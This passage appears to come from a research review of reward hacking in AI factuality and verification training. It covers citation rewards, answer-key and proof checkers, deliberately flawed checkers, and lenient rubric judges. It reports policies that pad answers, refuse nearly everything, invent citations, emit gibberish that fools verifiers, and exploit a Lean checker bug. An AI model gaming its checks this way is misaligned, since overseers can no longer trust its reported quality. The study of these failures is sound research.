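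Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the answers from each method that produced long ones, and they describe this as reward hacking. Their data clearly show that the reward credits such claims, but not that training on it led the model to make them. The VeriScore-trained model included them in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the models that produced long answers. When irrelevant claims earned no credit, its precision on biographies fell by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On a set of general questions, its precision fell by 15.3 points, compared with 12.7 for the untrained model.

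The reproduction is too limited to show whether the VeriScore reward works. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, while the original training updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the results reveal little about the effects, good or bad, of training on this reward for longer. Their first run also left out the relevance term, though a second run with it gave nearly the same results. Each method had only one training run on the common benchmark, so luck could account for some of the small differences.

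Their findings about measurement are firmer. When they checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, whereas all the methods that wrote at length had been within 7 points of one another. The VeriScore-trained model and FLAME moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, perhaps often because the article didn't mention them. The choice of evidence can therefore affect the result more than the choice of training method.

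Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims from the six models for the human audit, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. The earlier figures of 97% for accepted claims and 65% for rejected ones describe VeriScore's accuracy where the two agreed. Together with its overall agreement of 84%, they imply a false-positive rate p of about 0.07, a false-negative rate n of about 0.19 and a Youden's index J of about 0.74. That is a good training signal by the standard for random errors. The relevance filter was less reliable, as the researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Padding counts towards measured precision without the filter, but the filtered figures probably exaggerate how much padding there is.

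The sample deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates may differ in ordinary use. The researchers judged each claim only from the search results they were shown, so the audit tested whether VeriScore's verdicts matched the evidence and would miss a falsehood that the search results repeat.

### How much of the gain is real

A second re-run also gives mixed results. *Only Say What You Know* retrained several models with both rewards and scored them by VeriScore's F1. The last column is its own method:

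| Starting model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Any contradiction fails | Training on filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama considerably and did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen3-8B results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose binary reward cut the biography error rate from 76.2% to 45.8% while keeping about as many correct claims. That should raise F1, but in the re-run the biography F1 moved only from 39.9 to 40.1. The gap could be due to the different training questions and judges the two projects used, or to researchers usually tuning their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

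The method in the last column uses a fact-checker to prepare training examples rather than as a live reward. VeriScore rates the steps of the model's reasoning, GPT-5 removes from the final answer whatever depends on unreliable steps, and the model then learns from the edited examples. Because the model doesn't try thousands of answers against the checker, it can't search for ways to exploit it. Any bias in VeriScore's labels still passes into the examples, and VeriScore also grades the result. The three Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, so part of the improvement again comes from leaving claims out.

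The best evidence that training can reduce falsehoods comes from short questions with answer keys, which can be graded without VeriScore or retrieved web pages. In the experiment with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to these questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy when it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all questions it got right fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the team told both models to guess, the trained one was right 20.6% of the time and the starting model 20.2%.

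The model had thus learned to hold back answers it was likely to get wrong, without gaining or losing much knowledge. This made it more truthful and counters the confident guessing that human ratings can encourage. The case that such training improves long answers is weaker but still reasonable. It rests on the experiments by the two Chen teams and on a test by Amatya and colleagues, who found that FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model. The gain persisted when they replaced web search with an index of Wikipedia. The benefit in long answers is probably moderate, and its size depends heavily on the model, the training and the evidence used to measure it.

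### What exposed the hacks

In each case, the measure of factuality looked good, and something else revealed the problem:

| Hack | What the factuality measure showed | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| True statements off the question (VeriScore reward with a bonus for detail) | Precision of 74.5%, the highest in the experiment | GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers, and the researchers then examined the new ones |
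| Brief, empty answers (binary reward with a weak penalty for drifting) | Fewer errors | AlpacaEval's LLM judge |
| Brief answers and no searches (medical agent) | A high rate of supported claims | Counts of characters and searches |
| Refusing nearly every question (KnowRL's released model) | Accuracy almost three times as high | A count of refusals |

Better fact-checking would have caught almost none of this. The statements about garden design and immigration law were true, and VeriScore correctly marked them as supported. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, these are specification errors, because the developers asked for supported claims when they wanted useful answers. The medical agent's switch to Chinese is the exception, because the policy had learned to produce text that the checker could not assess properly.

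An outsider could also notice these hacks easily, because length, language, refusals and relevance are visible without any knowledge of the subject. A program can measure most of them, but someone still had to think of measuring them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have other shortcuts they haven't discovered.

A policy that learned to state falsehoods VeriScore accepts would be much harder to catch. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with one set of language models during training and another in the final test, which guards against quirks of a particular model. But both versions searched the web and applied the same definition of support, so a mistake repeated across many web pages could pass both, and no person checked the answers. Amatya and colleagues audited claims that VeriScore accepted from their six models and found that few lacked support in the search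 results, which is some reassurance. But those models had trained too little to test the checker hard, and nobody has published a similar audit of a policy trained on VeriScore for the full length.

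## Experiments on citations: rewarding them and asking for them

A policy that cites sources supplies the evidence along with the claim. Developers can reward citations by counting them, or by checking whether each source exists, is relevant and supports the claim. Researchers have tried each approach, with different side effects.

### Counting citations without checking them

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that ignored whether anything in the answer was right. It added up an answer's citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Each feature counted as its distance from the untrained model's average, in standard deviations and capped at 3. The model trained on 476 yes-or-no legal questions, and the prompt told it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The results on 320 other questions were:

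| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers with the required last line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct among those | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving a yes or no. Sahoo and Shenk compare it to a lawyer who sounds impressive but never commits to a position. However, the software limited answers to 256 tokens, while the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this cutoff from a learned reluctance to answer, and that a test with a higher limit would distinguish them.

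Their formal argument that avoiding an answer is optimal is inconclusive. It relies on the assumption that adding the last line leaves the three features unchanged. A long essay then earns the same reward with or without an answer, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to answer, and its only reason to leave the answer out is the length limit.

The citations show how little a format check can do. The check accepted any case name in which both parties' names had at least three letters. In the trained model's answers to a smaller set of 84 questions, a program found 12 case names, and all passed. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles a real Supreme Court case, *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and *Shoe v. Washington* is probably a shortened form of another real case, *International Shoe v. Washington*. Sahoo and Shenk did not establish how many of the 12 were invented. They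 recommend rewarding only citations that a program can find in a case-law database.

### Rewarding references that exist

A Stanford course project tried this kind of reward on medical references. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite papers from memory, without a search tool. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes and accepted it if the details matched a record closely enough. If V of an answer's N references exist, the reward is

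R = (V − 2(N − V))/N − 0.1u,

where u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of references that failed the lookup fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps. The number of verified references rose from 168 to 287, although the model gave only slightly more references per answer. Further training made the results slightly worse. The improvement is real by this measure but modest. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better without this training, with 68.5% of its references failing.

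The trained model also cited famous papers more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This helped on some questions, such as one about irritable bowel syndrome, where the answer now began with a real review from that journal. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on exactly that, while the trained one cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this to the reward, which checks whether a cited paper exists but not whether it is relevant.

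Goyal concludes from a six-part audit that the improvement was not reward hacking. The audit found no increase in duplicated or recycled references, sentences stuffed with citations, or other signs of it. But the share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, fell from 54% to 14%, and the audit did not rule out that this helped the model pass. Goyal sees the drop as more careful citing, because an invented DOI can lead to the wrong paper. However, the program rejects a reference if its DOI belongs to a different paper, but searches by title and author if there is no DOI. A model that remembers a real paper but gets its DOI wrong can therefore pass by leaving the DOI out. Some of the 8.8-point improvement may have come from this rather than from remembering more papers.

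The reward can also be exploited by citing nothing, though the trained model didn't do this. Ignoring the small deduction for uncited sentences, an answer earns 3v − 2, where v is the share of its references that exist. This exceeds the −1 for citing nothing only if v is above one third. The trained model's share was about 23% and its average reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by leaving out all its references. Perhaps it rarely wrote answers without references during training, so there was little to reinforce.

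Goyal calls the lookup "unspoofable". In a test on 47 references with known status, it accepted no false references but rejected about 7.7% of the genuine ones. Naboulsi tested a different lookup by comparing verdicts from several databases with hand-made labels for 50 citations, and the verdicts matched the labels for only 46%. One reason is that a lookup cannot distinguish a citation that does not exist from one that its databases don't cover. In another sample, only 12 of the 20 citations the lookup had confirmed were correct. These samples are small, but they show that even whether a citation exists can be hard to check automatically.

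### Rewarding sources that support the claim

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, also rewarded relevance and support. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write research reports that cite the snippets it retrieved. The main reward was based on lists of criteria for a good answer, and a smaller reward was based on the citations.

To compute the citation reward, a program extracts the answer's claims, and GPT-4.1-mini gives each cited claim two scores. Support, r, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 otherwise. Relevance, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. An uncited claim gets p = 1, and its r is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. Shao and colleagues call r recall and p precision. Each claim's score is

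f = 2rp/(r + p),

or 0 if r and p are both 0. If F is the average of f over all claims, and V is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, the citation reward is

0.6F + 0.4V.

The invented answer about the Velm Bridge from the introduction shows how this works. The museum's page supports the year but contradicts the cost. Of the two uncited claims, the one about the ferry needs a citation and the opinion does not. The four claims score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so F = 0.5. The single identifier is valid, so V = 1 and the reward is 0.70. Changes to the answer have these effects:

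| Version of the answer | F | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Invented identifier added to the ferry claim | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Cost corrected to 1.2 million | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| False cost kept, but cited to a retrieved blog that repeats it | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Three more opinions added | 0.71 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ten sentences copied from the museum page and cited to it | 0.86 | 1 | 0.91 |

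The reward penalizes the invented identifier and the misreported cost, which a count of citations would not. But finding a source that repeats the error gets the same reward as correcting it, and copying gets the highest reward.

Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of reward hacking, because a model can raise its citation precision by repeating retrieved text word for word. To counter this, another language model compares several answers to the same question during training and writes new criteria for the main reward, including negative ones that penalize bad habits such as copying. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the model copied or how completely the criteria stopped it. Like the relevance term that Chen and colleagues added to VeriScore, this remedy depends on a second evaluator that assesses something other than whether the evidence supports the claims.

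Reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on 100 questions about scientific literature. The judge in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the judge used in training, so the improvement did not depend on the training judge's biases. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched that reward off after 650 of 4,000 steps because scores had levelled off and the many judge calls slowed training. The model seems to have kept citing well for a while without it, since two copies, one with the reward and one without, did about equally well from step 650 to step 1,300. Citation quality later dropped, and the researchers switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps.

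They also suspect that models learned to tailor their answers to the training judge. A version that skipped the initial training on example answers got the highest training reward but did much worse on outside benchmarks. The gap could be due to reward hacking, though the benchmarks also used different criteria. The comparison covers the whole reward, not just the part for citations.

### Penalizing surplus citations

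Shao and colleagues' formula also doesn't necessarily penalize irrelevant citations, because the judge receives all the snippets cited for a claim joined together. As long as one of them supports the claim, a policy could cite everything it retrieved and leave the reader to find the relevant passage.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a penalty to prevent this. They trained a search agent with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents. Their main aim was to teach it when to decline to answer, but an LLM judge also scored its citations. Coverage, from 0 to 1, measures whether the cited documents contain every fact needed for the answer. Redundancy is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many irrelevant documents the agent cites. The researchers standardize each score within a group of 16 attempts, by subtracting the group's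 average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then combine them:

2 × correctness + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy.

Suppose that all 16 attempts are correct, and that half of them cite every document. If the other half cite only the documents they need, coverage is the same for all and doesn't affect the scores. The selective attempts then score +1 and the others −1, so training favours selective citing. But if the selective attempts each miss one necessary document, their standardized coverage is −1, while the others' is +1. Citing everything then scores 3 − 1 = +2, and citing selectively scores −2. The penalty discourages surplus citations only when leaving them out doesn't reduce coverage. If all 16 attempts cite everything, redundancy doesn't vary and the penalty has no effect.

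The judge's prompt also includes the correct answer and a list of the facts that the agent should cite, which come from the training datasets and would not be available for an open question. The judge can therefore match citations to the list instead of working out what a good answer needs.

### Asking for citations

These experiments changed the reward, while Naboulsi compared already-trained models under different prompts, after publicly registering the predictions and the analysis. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions called for a well-known source, a third for an obscure one and a third for one that doesn't exist. The main analysis used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of models: three base models, which had only learned to predict text, and three later stages of each. One prompt asked only the question,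 another also asked for at least two citations, and a third asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. The last two rows add three more checkpoints:

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, 12 checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
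| Base, 15 checkpoints | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, 15 checkpoints | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The request's effect on post-trained models therefore exceeded its effect on base models by 47.8 points with 12 checkpoints and 41.5 with 15. When asked for citations, the original base models mostly gave none, so the smaller effect on them does not mean they were more honest. The added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, did cite sources, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in fabrication among post-trained models is the solid finding. Length does not explain it, since the share of answers with fabrications was 28.4 points higher when citations were requested than when a long answer was.

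Post-training also raised fabrication overall. On questions about obscure sources, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. This rise was not significantly steeper than the rise for well-known sources in an analysis of 12 checkpoints, and it was slightly less steep in an analysis of 15. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure sources, where the pressure to fabricate should be greatest because a source exists but the model probably cannot recall it. The second analysis is better evidence against this prediction because it had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, compared with 73% for the first.

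The timing of the rise also weakens the case for reward hacking. Most of the rise had already occurred by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which the models imitate example answers and no evaluator scores the answers they write themselves. A simpler explanation, which Naboulsi also raises, is that post-trained models have learned to follow instructions, so they supply two sources when asked for two, whether or not they know any.

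But an evaluator that doesn't check sources could easily encourage fabrication. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. The preference model was therefore mostly rewarding the number of citations, as Sahoo and Shenk did deliberately. Naboulsi did not examine the rewards used to train these checkpoints, and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. Goyal did change the reward and reduced fabrication, which shows that a reward can affect fabrication but not that earlier rewards caused it.

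The absolute rates depend on an LLM judge with web search, which re-examined the citations that the databases had not confirmed. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the automated verdicts caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations they called fabricated were. Partway through 31,980 judgements, the judge began to do less checking, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. The amount of checking later recovered, but that share stayed at about 50%. The mix of citations had barely changed, so the rise came from a change in the judge. Naboulsi found little evidence that the shift affected some prompts more than others, so the comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the rates. In a training run, such a shift would change the reward, possibly without anyone noticing. The judge also had a label for real sources that do not support the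 claim but never used it, so the study measures only whether sources exist.

### What each level of checking leaves

Each added check removes the reward for one kind of bad citation but leaves others:

| What the reward checks | What it discourages | What can still earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations only | No kind of bad citation | Invented sources |
| Existence | Invented sources | Real papers that are off the topic |
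| Existence, relevance and support | Off-topic sources and misreported facts | Copied text, surplus citations and errors that a source repeats |
| Coverage, with a penalty for surplus | Citing everything, if selective citing covers the same facts | Surplus citations that fill gaps in coverage, and errors in the source |

Discouraging a behaviour does not eliminate it, since 76.7% of references still failed Goyal's lookup. The checks also become harder to carry out. A database can settle many questions of existence, but relevance and support require a judge that reads the source, and coverage requires a list of what the answer should contain. None of these rewards tests faithfulness or whether the source is right. In the bridge example, someone would still have to decide whether to trust the museum or the blog.

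## Training experiments with answer keys, tests and rubrics

An ordinary program can check a number against an answer key or a formal proof against the rules of logic, while checking a claim against a web page takes a language model. Training on checks that an ordinary program can do depends least on anyone noticing errors. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, extend this kind of training to open-ended questions, but a language model has to apply them.

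### Answer keys and test suites

Programs that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that such rule-based checkers can fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or an angle of 0.5π with 90 degrees. Gupta and Joshi report that such programs accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. The programs also reject right answers more often as models improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules often fail to match.

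These rejections make training less effective. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a rule-based checker alone and once with a small language model rechecking every answer the rules rejected. Rechecking raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and made training take about a quarter longer. In general science, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, it added 3.6 points.

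Rules occasionally accept wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of common mathematics checkers in which one setup accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A policy could gain little from this flaw, because it would have to solve the problem before it could give an answer that was off by one.

Test suites for programs more often err by accepting incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, in which the original tests accepted some programs that a larger suite rejected, though only about half of these turned out to be wrong. A deliberate search for incorrect repairs that pass the tests found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs.

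### Proof checkers

A mathematician or a model can write a theorem and its proof in the language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows, whether or not anyone has read the proof.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published a Lean proof. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many other results about hard problems. Lean's kernel had checked each step of the proof, so confidence in the refutation did not depend on a reader spotting every possible mistake.

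Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out the next day that people still have to check what the formal statement means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked it and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still subexponential. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A reader who concluded from the theorem that 3-SAT had become easier in practice would therefore be wrong, even though every step of the proof is correct.

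Formal statements often fail to match the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an exercise about vector spaces whose formal version omits the theorem's requirement that the space be finite-dimensional. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. This makes "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true for ordinary integers, so a model could never earn a reward for proving the natural-number version.

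This audit produced the 4,833 findings in formal problems, but only 398 of them come with a mechanical proof of the defect. The others are warnings, and some problems count more than once because the audit covered several versions of the same collections. A program can flag a risky subtraction but cannot determine whether a statement captures what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for such mismatches, but a person has to confirm what the models find.

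The software around the kernel can fail too. Before Lean version 4.20, a bug let one command report success without a full kernel check, and at least three proofs credited to the trained model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The proofs show that a prover can benefit from a bug, but they don't show that training taught it to look for one.

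### Planting errors in a checker

To find out what a checker's errors do to a policy, Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these exactly, so the researchers could plant a known flaw in the checker used for training and still measure true accuracy. They trained for 500 steps and then tested each model on 500 new sums:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
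|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

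In both of the last two flaws, a single word guarantees the reward, but the results differ because of what the models write along with it. After the polite opening, they usually work through the sum properly, so accuracy stops improving too early but does not collapse. After the name of the programming language, they write code that they cannot run and then make up its output, so rewarding the word also rewards guessing.

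Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage. They standardize each answer's true reward within its group and average the results over the set S of answers that contain the trigger:

C = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y),

where A*(y) is the standardized true reward of answer y. C is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. The researchers then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. These four show the pattern for OLMo3-7B:

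| Share of answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

With the second phrase, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The fourth phrase was about equally bad for accuracy but less common, and the model stopped using it before the flaw could cause harm.

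The programming-language flaw also became harmless when the checker accepted the trick only half the time. A right answer then always earned the full reward, while the trick earned half of it on average. Early in training, the trick would still have earned more reward because the models got only about a fifth of the sums right, but their accuracy probably passed 50% before the trick could spread. When the trick worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps.

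Wrongly rejecting answers did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse models, probably because it pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

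Using a perfect checker at every tenth step recovered most of the accuracy lost to the milder flaws, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly.

The main results held across three random seeds, other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. However, an instruction-tuned model never wrote the name of the programming language, so that flaw did not affect its training. Whether a flawed checker ruins training can therefore depend on the model being trained.

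### A more accurate checker that was easier to fool

Huang and colleagues ran into flaws that nobody had planted. To improve the small model that gave second opinions, they fine-tuned it to check answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the model then recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

Training a policy against this improved checker went well for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, as measured by GPT-4o, which graded 1,000 answers at each checkpoint against the key. The policy had started to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. Even the policy's best checkpoint, saved before the collapse, scored 55.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the original checker.

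Huang and colleagues then tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of deceptive non-answer. Fine-tuning had made their own checker more vulnerable to some kinds. For example, it accepted misleading preambles 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Larger general-purpose models accepted fewer non-answers on average, but a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 12% of them.

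xVerify, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, almost never fell for these tricks. A policy trained against it showed no sign of hacking, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives deceptive text something to steer. This is plausible, but xVerify also had different training, and they ran only one policy against it.

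The original small model accepted an empty symbol as correct 23.6% of the time, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the trick. So if no hack appears in one training run, that is only weak evidence that the checker is safe for a stronger policy.

### Rubrics and lenient checkers

A rubric for a medical question might include the criteria "says that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" and "recommends a blood test and explains why". Each criterion has a weight. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

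In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Because only the judge differed, disagreements with the panel point to errors by the checker rather than faults in the rubric.

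Before training, the strong checker agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak checker agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it usually erred by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit for 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it for 4.4%.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

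| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the checkers' overall error rates, partly because criteria whose verdict has just changed are often borderline. Some of the rise could occur without any hacking, because once the policy has met the easy criteria, fewer real improvements remain and errors make up more of the new credit. But the share did not rise with the strong checker. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak checker improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong checker kept improving.

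Both checkers made mostly the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, and accepted answers that mentioned the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. A human rater who skims an answer could easily make the same mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not need a panel. They added the rubric to the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak checker, the gap stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. The method relies on the policy's understanding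 of the rubric, so it would probably miss an error that the policy and the checker share.

### When the rubric is at fault

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family, which regrades answers every 20 steps. The paper counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. But both judges follow the same rubric, so this method cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

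To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained on medical questions with the strong checker. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

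| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%.

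Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for covering particular topics and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers four topics scores 5/10. A long answer that covers eight topics but contains several falsehoods scores 8/10, even if the checker applies the rubric perfectly. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, has the opposite weakness because it rewards leaving claims out.

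The evidence for this explanation is correlational because nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once with each setup, and language models supplied all the ratings. Still, LLM judges usually favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is hard to dismiss as bias. HealthBench's rising score under the strong checker does not contradict that preference, because about three quarters of the benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something.

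The strong checker reduced the problem. In medicine, overall quality dropped less than half as much as with the weak checker, and in science the drop shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also fooled the stronger judge that was supposed to expose hacking.

### Checkers that rank answers correctly

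Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that some flawed checkers do no harm. In their task, rules allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model has to explain a decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features those were. The score combines the share of cited features that mattered (precision) with the share of necessary features that the model cited (recall), as F1 does.

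Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half an error. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps. Its true score at the start was 0.731, and two figures in the last column mean two runs:

| Checker | Ranking errors | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
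| Works from an outdated set of rules | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot distinguish some similar features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge reads the explanation | 9% | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The checker with outdated rules scored explanations far too low, by 0.31 to 0.38 at the end of training, but training with it still produced a good model. Training depends on how the answers to a question score relative to each other, so a penalty that falls equally on all of them has no effect, and this checker mostly ranked the answers correctly.

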